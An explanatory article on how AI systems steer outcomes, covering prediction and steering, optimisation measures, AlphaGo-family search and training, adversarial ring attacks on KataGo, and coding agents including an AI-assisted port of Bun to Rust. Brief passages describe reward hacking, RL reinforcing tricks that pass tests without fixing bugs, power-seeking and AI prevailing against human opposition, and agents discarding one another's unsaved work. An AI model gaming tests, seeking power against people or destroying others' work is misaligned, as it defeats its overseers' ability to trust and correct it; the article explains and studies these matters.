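# How goal-directed AI systems steer outcomes in Go, code and mathematics, and whether they can do so in the physical world

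## What does it mean for an AI system to steer outcomes?

An AI system steers outcomes when it chooses actions so that the results fall within a preferred set, across a range of starting points and disturbances. A Go program places stones to win the game, a coding agent edits files until a set of tests passes, and a theorem-proving system rewrites formal steps until a proof checker accepts them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Whether such systems can also steer the physical world is harder to answer, partly because people mean different things by the question.

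### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and sees the result. A robot vacuum cleaner is one example. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, which for the vacuum cleaner means the rooms of a flat and everything in them. The objective is the score or condition that someone trained or told the agent to reach, such as a floor with no dust on it. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, such as "if the bumper touches something, back up and turn". In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes the rule by hand.

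Reinforcement learning is one way to get such a policy. It makes actions more likely when they led to a higher score. A system that uses search tries out possible sequences of actions, in a model or by repeated attempts, before committing to one, as a driver might compare routes on a map before setting off. Both methods need some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one, and a verifier does this automatically. A lock is a verifier for keys, because only the right key turns it. A simulator is a program that imitates an environment so that a system can practise without the expense of using the real one, as pilots practise engine failures on the ground.

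Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what it was meant to measure. For example, a child who gets pocket money for keeping the bedroom floor clear might push everything under the bed instead of tidying up.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, define intelligence by what it does. In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common internally, but both turn another form of energy into motion. They describe intelligence as doing two things, predicting what one will observe and steering, which means picking actions that lead to some chosen outcome.

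Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because prediction has a natural scoring rule and steering does not. The rule is not obvious, though. If a trainer rewards a predictor according to the number it assigns to whatever turns out to be true, the predictor soon assigns a huge number to every possibility, which is a very simple form of reward hacking. Requiring the numbers to add up to 100 percent does not fix the problem, because the predictor still scores higher by exaggerating. If the sky has an 80 percent chance of being blue, a predictor that reports 100 percent for blue scores 0.8 on average, while an honest report of 80 and 20 percent scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term, but the conclusion stands.)

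Scoring a predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth rewards honest reports. If the chance of a blue sky is 80 percent and the predictor reports a chance of q, its average score is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. A predictor that reports 100 percent receives an unlimited penalty on the first grey day. The total score is also the same whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as two questions or as one combined question. Yudkowsky and Soares note that no other rule both rewards honesty and has this property.

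Predictors that start from the same information should come to agree as they improve, because they are scored by the same rule against the same reality. Any two good systems trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black. Systems that steer can be equally skilled and still aim for different outcomes, just as two generals on opposite sides of a war can. Judging how well a system steers therefore requires knowing what it prefers. If someone ends up with a pineapple pizza, we need to know whether they like pineapple to judge whether they steered well.

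Yudkowsky and Soares support the split with a result from decision theory, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As they roughly state it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a "utility function", a set of numbers for how much each outcome is worth. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the utilities. They conclude that more data and computing power will often fix a system's mistaken predictions, but that nothing comparable pushes the outcomes it pursues toward the ones its makers intended.

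That lesson matters less in Go or formal proof, where the rules define success exactly and a system can be trained for it directly, than where the objective is a stand-in for something people find hard to write down. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that prediction and steering also mix in practice. A system may have to steer to predict an unfamiliar physical effect, for example by designing an experiment and changing the plan when it finds halfway through that its magnets are too weak. Systems with different goals may also take similar steps, just as a driving lesson is useful wherever the pupil means to go. The thesis of instrumental convergence extends this idea to power, which it holds is useful for many final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the thesis formally.

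### Why the winner is easier to foresee than the moves

Stockfish is a chess program far stronger than any human player. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play those moves, so they would be at least as good at chess as Stockfish. Yet almost anybody can predict who will win when Stockfish plays a human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this example and ask how the result can be easier to predict than the moves, given that the rules are public and the result follows strictly from the moves. They answer that nobody can work out all the consequences of the rules. A surprising move from a stronger player is evidence about consequences that the observer had not worked out.

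Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier using people instead of programs. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player asked to guess the next move would make the same guess for either man. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore changes only the weak player's forecast of the result, by making positions that Kasparov has won seem more probable. In another example from the essay, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will arrive, given that the friend wants to get there, drives competently and knows the streets.

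So the forecast requires both a goal and enough skill, which are separate properties of a system. *Steering systems*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, gives the example of Stockfish, which steers toward checkmate at both difficulty level 1 and level 9 but is much better at it at level 9. The forecast also requires an environment where skill can affect the outcome. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* ranks domains by how much intelligence helps, from fair roulette (not at all) through blackjack (slightly) to chess and Go.

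Where the physical world belongs on that scale is one of the main disagreements in the subject. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the lesson from chess directly, arguing that the smarter the AI, the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. *Steering systems* supports this with the intuition that the laws of physics allow far more rearrangement than the rules of chess do, but grants that others expect dramatic feats to take much greater ability. The intuition seems right about what physics permits, but it doesn't settle how much of that a system could find with the observations and attempts available to it. Moreover, confidence in Stockfish rests on a long record of games on a board where nothing outside the rules can interfere.

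### Measuring how much a system steers

*Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a number for this. List all possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and count those at least as good as the one the system reached. Divide by the total and take the base-2 logarithm with the sign reversed:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

Steering can be measured in bits, as −log₂ of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached. If a panel has ten on/off switches and a door opens only when all of them are on, then one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings opens the door, and a system that opens it scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

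The number of bits depends heavily on how outcomes are counted, even when the system and the door stay the same. If the observer of the switch panel records only how many switches are on, there are eleven possible outcomes, and the open door is worth log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Or suppose that each switch, left alone, is on nine times in ten. Then all ten are on about 35 percent of the time by default, and weighting outcomes by these default chances gives about 1.5 bits. Yudkowsky's essay accounts for this with a "measure" over outcomes, meaning a weighting that describes what would happen without optimisation. But a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that finding the right default is nearly the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and measuring that difference requires a good deal of knowledge about both places.

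Another objection, from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, is that the formula leaves out the number of attempts. This matters for AI because a program that tries 1,024 random settings and keeps the best will get roughly 10 bits with no skill at all, as long as a verifier can recognise the winner. Each further bit doubles the number of attempts. Thirty bits takes about a billion, which would take about 18 minutes at a microsecond each and about three million years at a day each. Yudkowsky concedes that for most real problems nobody can calculate the exact number of bits. The measure is most useful as a way of thinking about how small a target a system has hit, and it should be reported with the number of attempts.

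Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at recovery instead of improbability. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (the "basin of attraction") toward a small target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x, computes the slope of (x² − 2)², takes a small step downhill, and repeats. If the guess is overwritten while the program is running, the next steps correct it, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, however. The essay counts every number the computer can store as a valid start, but from a negative guess the program moves toward minus the square root of two.

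A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, weakly. A barrier would stop the ball, but adding a robot whose goal is to get it down creates a combined system that can cope with the barrier and so steers more robustly toward the same target. Flint's definition includes things that nobody would call agents, such as trees, but excludes a satellite that does not return to its orbit after being nudged. Flint also distinguishes systems by whether a small change can give them a different target. Changing a few memory registers can send a robot carrying a vase to a different spot, while no such small change will send the rolling ball to a different valley. The robot's changeable target is a physical example of Yudkowsky and Soares's free destination.

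Flint also observes that a system may withstand disturbances to the thing it is working on and still be fragile itself. The robot can still do its task if someone moves the vase, but many small changes to the robot would leave it inert. Similarly, Stockfish can respond to any legal move, but it stops working if someone unplugs the computer it runs on.

### What "wants" means

It is hard to talk about such systems without saying things like "Stockfish wants to win." Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives such statements a modest meaning, using a chess computer as its main example. One can predict the computer's moves from its physics, by tracing the currents through its circuits, or from its design, by following its program. When both become unmanageable, one can instead ascribe goals and information to the computer and work out the most reasonable move. Dennett called this the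 intentional stance. He was explicit that his definition does not say the computer really has beliefs and desires, and that the method works whether or not the computer is conscious. In this sense, "Stockfish wants checkmate" describes the program's behaviour without implying that it has feelings, and the description can be tested by whether it predicts what Stockfish does.

Some ascriptions of goals fail that test. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the supposed desire adds nothing. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about a coin that always lands heads. Ascribing a goal is useful when it predicts a result that one could not have predicted more easily another way, as it does with the airport and with Stockfish. Dennett also holds in the 1981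 paper that anything reliably predictable in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, but one can accept the method without that conclusion. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which applies Dennett's ideas to AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, instead of arguing over whether it is one.

The stance has a limit that matters particularly for AI. Two goals can predict the same behaviour in every situation seen so far but different behaviour in a new one. A vacuum cleaner whose goal is a clean floor and one whose goal is a zero reading on its dust sensor behave the same way until somebody covers the sensor.

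### Three questions in one

Asking whether AI can steer the physical world may mean asking whether it can control machines, such as a robot arm or a car. It may also mean asking whether AI can get results through experiments, firms and people. *Steering systems* describes a person shut in a room with an internet connection who takes a remote programming job and spends the wages on hiring others to build a house. An AI system with no body might do the same. A third possible meaning is whether AI could prevail against human opposition. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) uses this sense. The researcher thinks that models' need for enormous amounts of data is no reason to expect their power to steer the world to stop growing.

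Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A chess program with no arm can still play on a wooden board if a person moves the pieces for it, so an AI system might still get physical results through people even if robots are clumsy. Success with willing helpers is little evidence that a system could succeed against opponents. A person who opposes an AI system doesn't have to follow the rules of a game and can attack the computer itself, which was the vulnerable part of Flint's robot.

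People who expect AI to manage machines, institutions and people often reason from its record. The blog Philosophical Multicore points out that AI could not write working code until 2021 and could not do original mathematics a year ago, but now settles century-old conjectures every week. It therefore argues against assuming that AI will improve only at things it already does well. An extension of this argument to the physical world, not yet tested, is as follows. AI systems learned to steer Go games, then software, then mathematical proofs, and went from poor to formidable within years in each case. Each time, they improved in a general ability to find actions that achieve an objective, so that ability will extend to machines, institutions and people, including people who try to stop the AI.

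## How does a Go program steer a game toward a win?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's short history of its Go project, puts the number of possible board positions at about 10¹⁷⁰. No program can check every continuation, and for decades the best programs played at amateur level.

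DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, and AlphaZero, later the same year, used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. All of these programs combine a neural network, which quickly evaluates a position, with a search that checks and corrects that evaluation.

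### The network's opinion of a position

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero's single neural network, which has two outputs. The network receives the current board position, the previous seven positions, and whose turn it is. One output is a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass). The other is a value between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60 percent chance of winning, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

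The network can play without search by taking the move with the highest probability. Silver and colleagues measured its playing strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With the search added, it scored 5,185. The network therefore played very well alone but needed the search to reach superhuman strength.

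### Deciding which moves to look at

AlphaGo Zero uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, each legal move is a branch, and each reply is a smaller branch. Every simulation starts at the root and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position once. The program then goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move on it, and updates each move's average value. During training AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. (The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it to the end.)

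At each branch the search follows the move with the highest total of Q + U. Q is the average value found so far beyond that move, and U is a bonus:

U = c × prior × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the probability that the network gave the move at first sight, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The bonus is large for moves that looked promising at first sight and shrinks as the search visits them. Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has run 100 simulations from a position with two sensible moves:

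| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value (Q) | Bonus (U) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 96 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 10 ÷ 97 = 0.093 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.10 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.200 | 0.220 |

The next simulation goes to B, even though A has the better prior and average, because four visits give only a rough estimate of B's value. If that simulation reaches a position worth 0.42, B's average rises to 0.10 and its total to about 0.27, so B gets the following simulation too. If the position is worth −0.48, B's average drops to −0.08 and its total to about 0.09, so the search returns to A. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

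The search must also choose the opponent's replies. It uses the same network for those, so in effect it treats the opponent as playing the way the program does.

### Learning from its own games

AlphaGo Zero's network started with random settings, so its first opinions were worthless. To improve them, the program played against itself. For every turn it stored the position, the share of visits that each move had received in the search (π), and, once the game was over, the result for the player to move (z, which is +1 or −1). Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity, where p stands for the network's move probabilities and v for its value:

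(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term corrects the value. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, against 0.64 for a win. The second term, the logarithmic scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit shares. The network therefore learns to predict, without searching, which moves the search would favor after 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from these better predictions and finds better moves, which become the next training data.

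A program that always played its highest-rated move would train on few different positions. To add variety, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the prior move probabilities and, for the first 30 moves of each game, chose each move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. A new version of the network had to win more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best version before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

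The original papers report these results:

| Program | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 4.9 million | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
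| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60–40 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The AlphaZero figures come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), in which thinking time was fixed at one minute per move. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's search was almost a thousand times slower, but its network made up for this by picking out the lines worth examining.

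The researchers trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Only the training method carried over between games, and people had to run it from scratch for each one. This weakens the idea that these programs acquired a general ability to reach objectives, at least in board games.

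Go also provided ideal conditions for this method. Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move and who won, so they gave the program both a simulator and a verifier. With these, it could play its 29 million practice games using only computer time.

### Subgoals that nobody wrote in

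AlphaGo Zero's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of a game, with nothing for capturing stones or surrounding territory. Even so, three hours into training it was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do. At 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive, claiming territory and building influence, meaning strong positions that help later elsewhere on the board. At 70 hours it played a game with several connected battles that ended in a half-point win. Silver and colleagues had also left out a restriction, used in all earlier programs, against filling the empty points that keep a player's own groups alive, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn that such moves are usually very bad.

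The program developed these habits because positions where a player had followed them led to wins more often, so the network learned to assign those positions higher values. It was late to understand "ladders", long chains of forced captures that are among the first things human beginners learn. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the work, describes how the program found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries and later replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study and play the new sequences.

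Training can reward a move whose benefits appear much later, because it labels every position in a game with the final result. A good move at turn 40 of a game won at turn 240 gets as much credit for the win as the last move does. The winner's bad moves also get credit, but these errors tend to average out over millions of games. The value estimate can therefore favour a move that will help fifty turns later, even if no simulation extends that far.

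One of the example games in the AlphaZero paper shows this with a sacrifice. On move 19, playing white against Stockfish, AlphaZero made a quiet rook move and left a knight where the black king could take it, which it did. AlphaZero got no immediate compensation, but its pieces put pressure on the exposed king. Twenty moves later, a series of exchanges left AlphaZero with a rook against a knight, and it went on to win. Its programmers had not given it a value for a knight or a rule about sacrificing one for an attack, whereas Stockfish at that time used piece values that its programmers had chosen and tuned by hand.

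The best-known move by any of these programs is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press on it from above. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Silver recalls that some onlookers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000. If a move's prior is that low, the formula above (again with c at 1) gives it a bonus of only 0.01 even after 10,000 simulations of other moves. The search will rarely try such a move unless the usual ones score poorly or it has simulations to spare, and it will keep returning to the move only if the results are good. Move 37 is a useful example because AlphaGo's search overrode its priors, which came partly from human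 games.

Silver says that the stone became part of a pattern in the centre that won the game. That is plausible, but nobody can replay the game without the stone, so it's hard to say how much it contributed. Lee said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." An improbable move could upset the program too. Two games later, Lee played one that DeepMind also rates at 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo lost.

The reward also explains why such a program may give up points when it is ahead. A win by half a point and a win by fifty points both score +1. Suppose one move wins by about 20 points 90% of the time and loses otherwise, while another wins by half a point 97% of the time and loses otherwise. Their values are 0.80 and 0.94, so the program plays the second, which looks careless, or perhaps cautious, to a spectator. A program rewarded for its average margin would usually choose the first move.

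### Games with unknown rules or hidden information

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of the game to work out what follows each move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learns to predict what follows instead. One part of its network turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers. Another part takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third part produces move probabilities and a value from any of these lists. The search works much as before, but with predicted lists instead of real positions. Training only requires the lists to give the right rewards, values and move choices, so they don't need to resemble a board.

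MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and also mastered many Atari video games. It could search without being given the rules, but it still had to learn by playing the real games on a computer, which enforced the rules and scored the results with almost no time or expense.

In Go, chess and shogi, both players also see the whole board and take turns. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II and OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, two video games in which players see only part of the map and act continuously, at the same time as their opponents. Both programs chose actions with a policy that used current observations and some memory of the game so far, without a tree search during play. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft's public servers, but was not clearly better than the best professionals. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, but in a reduced version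 of Dota 2 with 17 of its more than 100 characters. These were strong results in much messier games, but neither program surpassed people by as much as Go programs do.

Hidden information changes what good play looks like. Libratus, a poker program, beat top professionals in 2017 with very large bets that were not part of expert play at the time, according to Dharna and colleagues. Cicero later added negotiation with human players in the board game Diplomacy. More recently, Obscuro was built for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that Obscuro plays at a superhuman level but can occasionally lose in two moves. White brings the queen out to attack the black king from a distance, and Obscuro sometimes makes a move that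 lets White take the king. Obscuro varies its moves because an opponent could exploit a predictable player, but a few of the variations are disastrous, so even a beginner has some chance of beating it. These losses are a minor drawback of playing well on average, and they differ from a blind spot, which an opponent can exploit repeatedly.

### How an amateur strategy beats a superhuman program

Go programs do have such a blind spot. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned in a similar way but played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers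 could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they did not use its internal settings. They trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to end the game by passing while KataGo was behind under the literal scoring rules used for computer Go. These wins were close to a technicality, and once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

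They then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and the rating often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. More search helped only a little. The adversary won 72 percent of 50 games against an unpatched KataGo searching ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search probably helps so little because the same network evaluates the position at the end of every line of play. If it misjudges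 ring-shaped groups everywhere, more simulations mostly repeat the mistake until one reaches the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a person can use its trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

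In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used a modest amount of search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued for more than a year. The second was an arms race in which they alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In every case they trained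 new adversaries against the finished defence. These are the results with the defender searching 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
| --- | --- |
| Extra training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three adversaries still used rings, with differences in size and shape that a person would find trivial. The defences had some effect. Another adversary, trained from an earlier starting point with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues had already suggested that much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical to find. But none of the defenders learned the general lesson about rings that a human novice can pick up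 from a short explanation.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself rarely sees positions it wouldn't steer into, and never faces an opponent with knowledge it lacks. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines how this can go wrong in games where the perfect move is known. The paper counts positions where the player to move should lose against correct play but wins the self-play game because the other side misses the winning line. Training then teaches the network that the losing position is good. In one case standard AlphaZero failed badly, but it succeeded when the researchers added a training signal tied to the property that defines perfect play in that game. The paper doesn't study KataGo, and the extra signal didn't always reduce the number of such positions. But the same process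 could explain the rings, since building one looks safe if neither copy of KataGo can capture it.

This limits the forecast that the stronger player will win. The forecast is very good when KataGo plays nearly anyone who tries to play well, but bad when it plays an amateur who has learned about rings. However, the attack needed a copy of the program that anyone could practise against and that never learned from its losses. A human professional who lost to a ring would be unlikely to lose to one again the next day. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while people are attacking it, so that it can also learn from its losses.

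## How do coding agents steer software toward a goal?

A coding agent is built on a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model can only produce text, so a second program, the scaffold, executes the commands it writes, such as those to open a file or run a test. The scaffold adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common scaffolds.

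Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer uses a discount code, which makes one of its tests fail. The agent searches the project for "discount", opens a file, and finds that the code adds tax before subtracting the discount. It swaps the two lines and runs the tests. The discount test now passes, but a refund test fails with an error message that points to another file. The agent opens that file, finds a second copy of the same calculation, corrects it, and runs the tests again. All the tests pass, so it stops. The agent didn't have to foresee the refund problem, because running the tests exposed it. Flint's square-root program recovers in the same way when someone overwrites its guess.

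### Learning from test results

A model learns much about programming from predicting text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then improves it, using tests to check its code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this kind of training with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

One common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, scores attempts relative to a group. The model tries the same task several times, the tests score each attempt, and the trainer compares each score with the group's average:

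advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the discount bug and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the network to make the tokens the model wrote in the passing attempts more probable, with a weight of 1.73, and those in the failing attempts less probable, with a weight of 0.58. This adjustment leaves out the tokens in file contents and error messages, since the model didn't choose them.

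Like AlphaGo Zero's value estimate, the group average sets the expected result. A passing attempt gets +2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but only +0.38 if seven pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt matches the average and the network learns nothing from the task. Trainers therefore need a supply of tasks that the model solves some of the time. In Go, self-play provides this automatically because the opponent is always about as strong as the player.

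Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so training makes a pointless detour more likely if the attempt passed, and a correct diagnosis less likely if a later typing error made the attempt fail. As with the winner's bad moves in Go, these errors tend to average out over many attempts. Useful habits, such as running the tests after each edit, grow stronger because they appear more often in passing attempts, although nobody rewards them directly. Tricks that pass the tests without fixing the bug grow stronger for the same reason.

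### Trying things for real

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a coding agent has no exact model of what each action will do, and it can often find out only by running the program. It also has far more actions to choose from: AlphaGo Zero picked among 362 moves, whereas a model with 100,000 possible tokens could write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token commands. Counting visits to each branch, as AlphaGo Zero does, would help little because almost no branch would come up twice.

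The agent instead works in an environment where mistakes do little harm. It can copy a project, try an edit in the copy, and then discard the copy, so the software in effect serves as its own exact simulator. Version control, a system that stores earlier states of the code, also lets the agent return to any saved version.

A coding agent can make up for a lot of unreliability by trying a task many times and using tests to identify a successful attempt. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of passing, eight independent attempts have a 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90 percent chance of producing at least one pass. But attempts by the same model are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran GPT-5 several times on each of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always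 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With that mix, even unlimited retries would only raise the success rate from around half to around two thirds.

### Moving Bun to a new language

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had kept causing crashes and leaks. In another language, Rust, the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many of these mistakes. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust.

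The translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026) found outside evidence that the translated code went into use. An installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

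The project had an unusually good verifier. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. The tests made more than a million individual checks on each main platform.

Those tests could not score much of the early work. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table for other agents to consult. They tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. They wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at the end of this stage.

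The compiler then found about 16,000 errors. A script saved them to a file, and the agents divided the list among themselves and worked through it. The next targets were for the program to print its version number, then run a single test file, then pass the whole suite. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

The guide, the table and the list of errors are instrumental steps, because they are not part of Bun and the agents made them to help with later work. They differ from AlphaZero's knight sacrifice because Sumner asked for most of them. The port is therefore good evidence that such steps help over a long task, but weaker evidence that agents would plan them unprompted.

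Sumner also made the main design decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the original structure. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and, when something went wrong, changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. About two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a folder began using version-control commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, including one another's. These commands do little harm when an agent works alone, but they can destroy other agents' work when dozens share the same files, so Sumner banned them.

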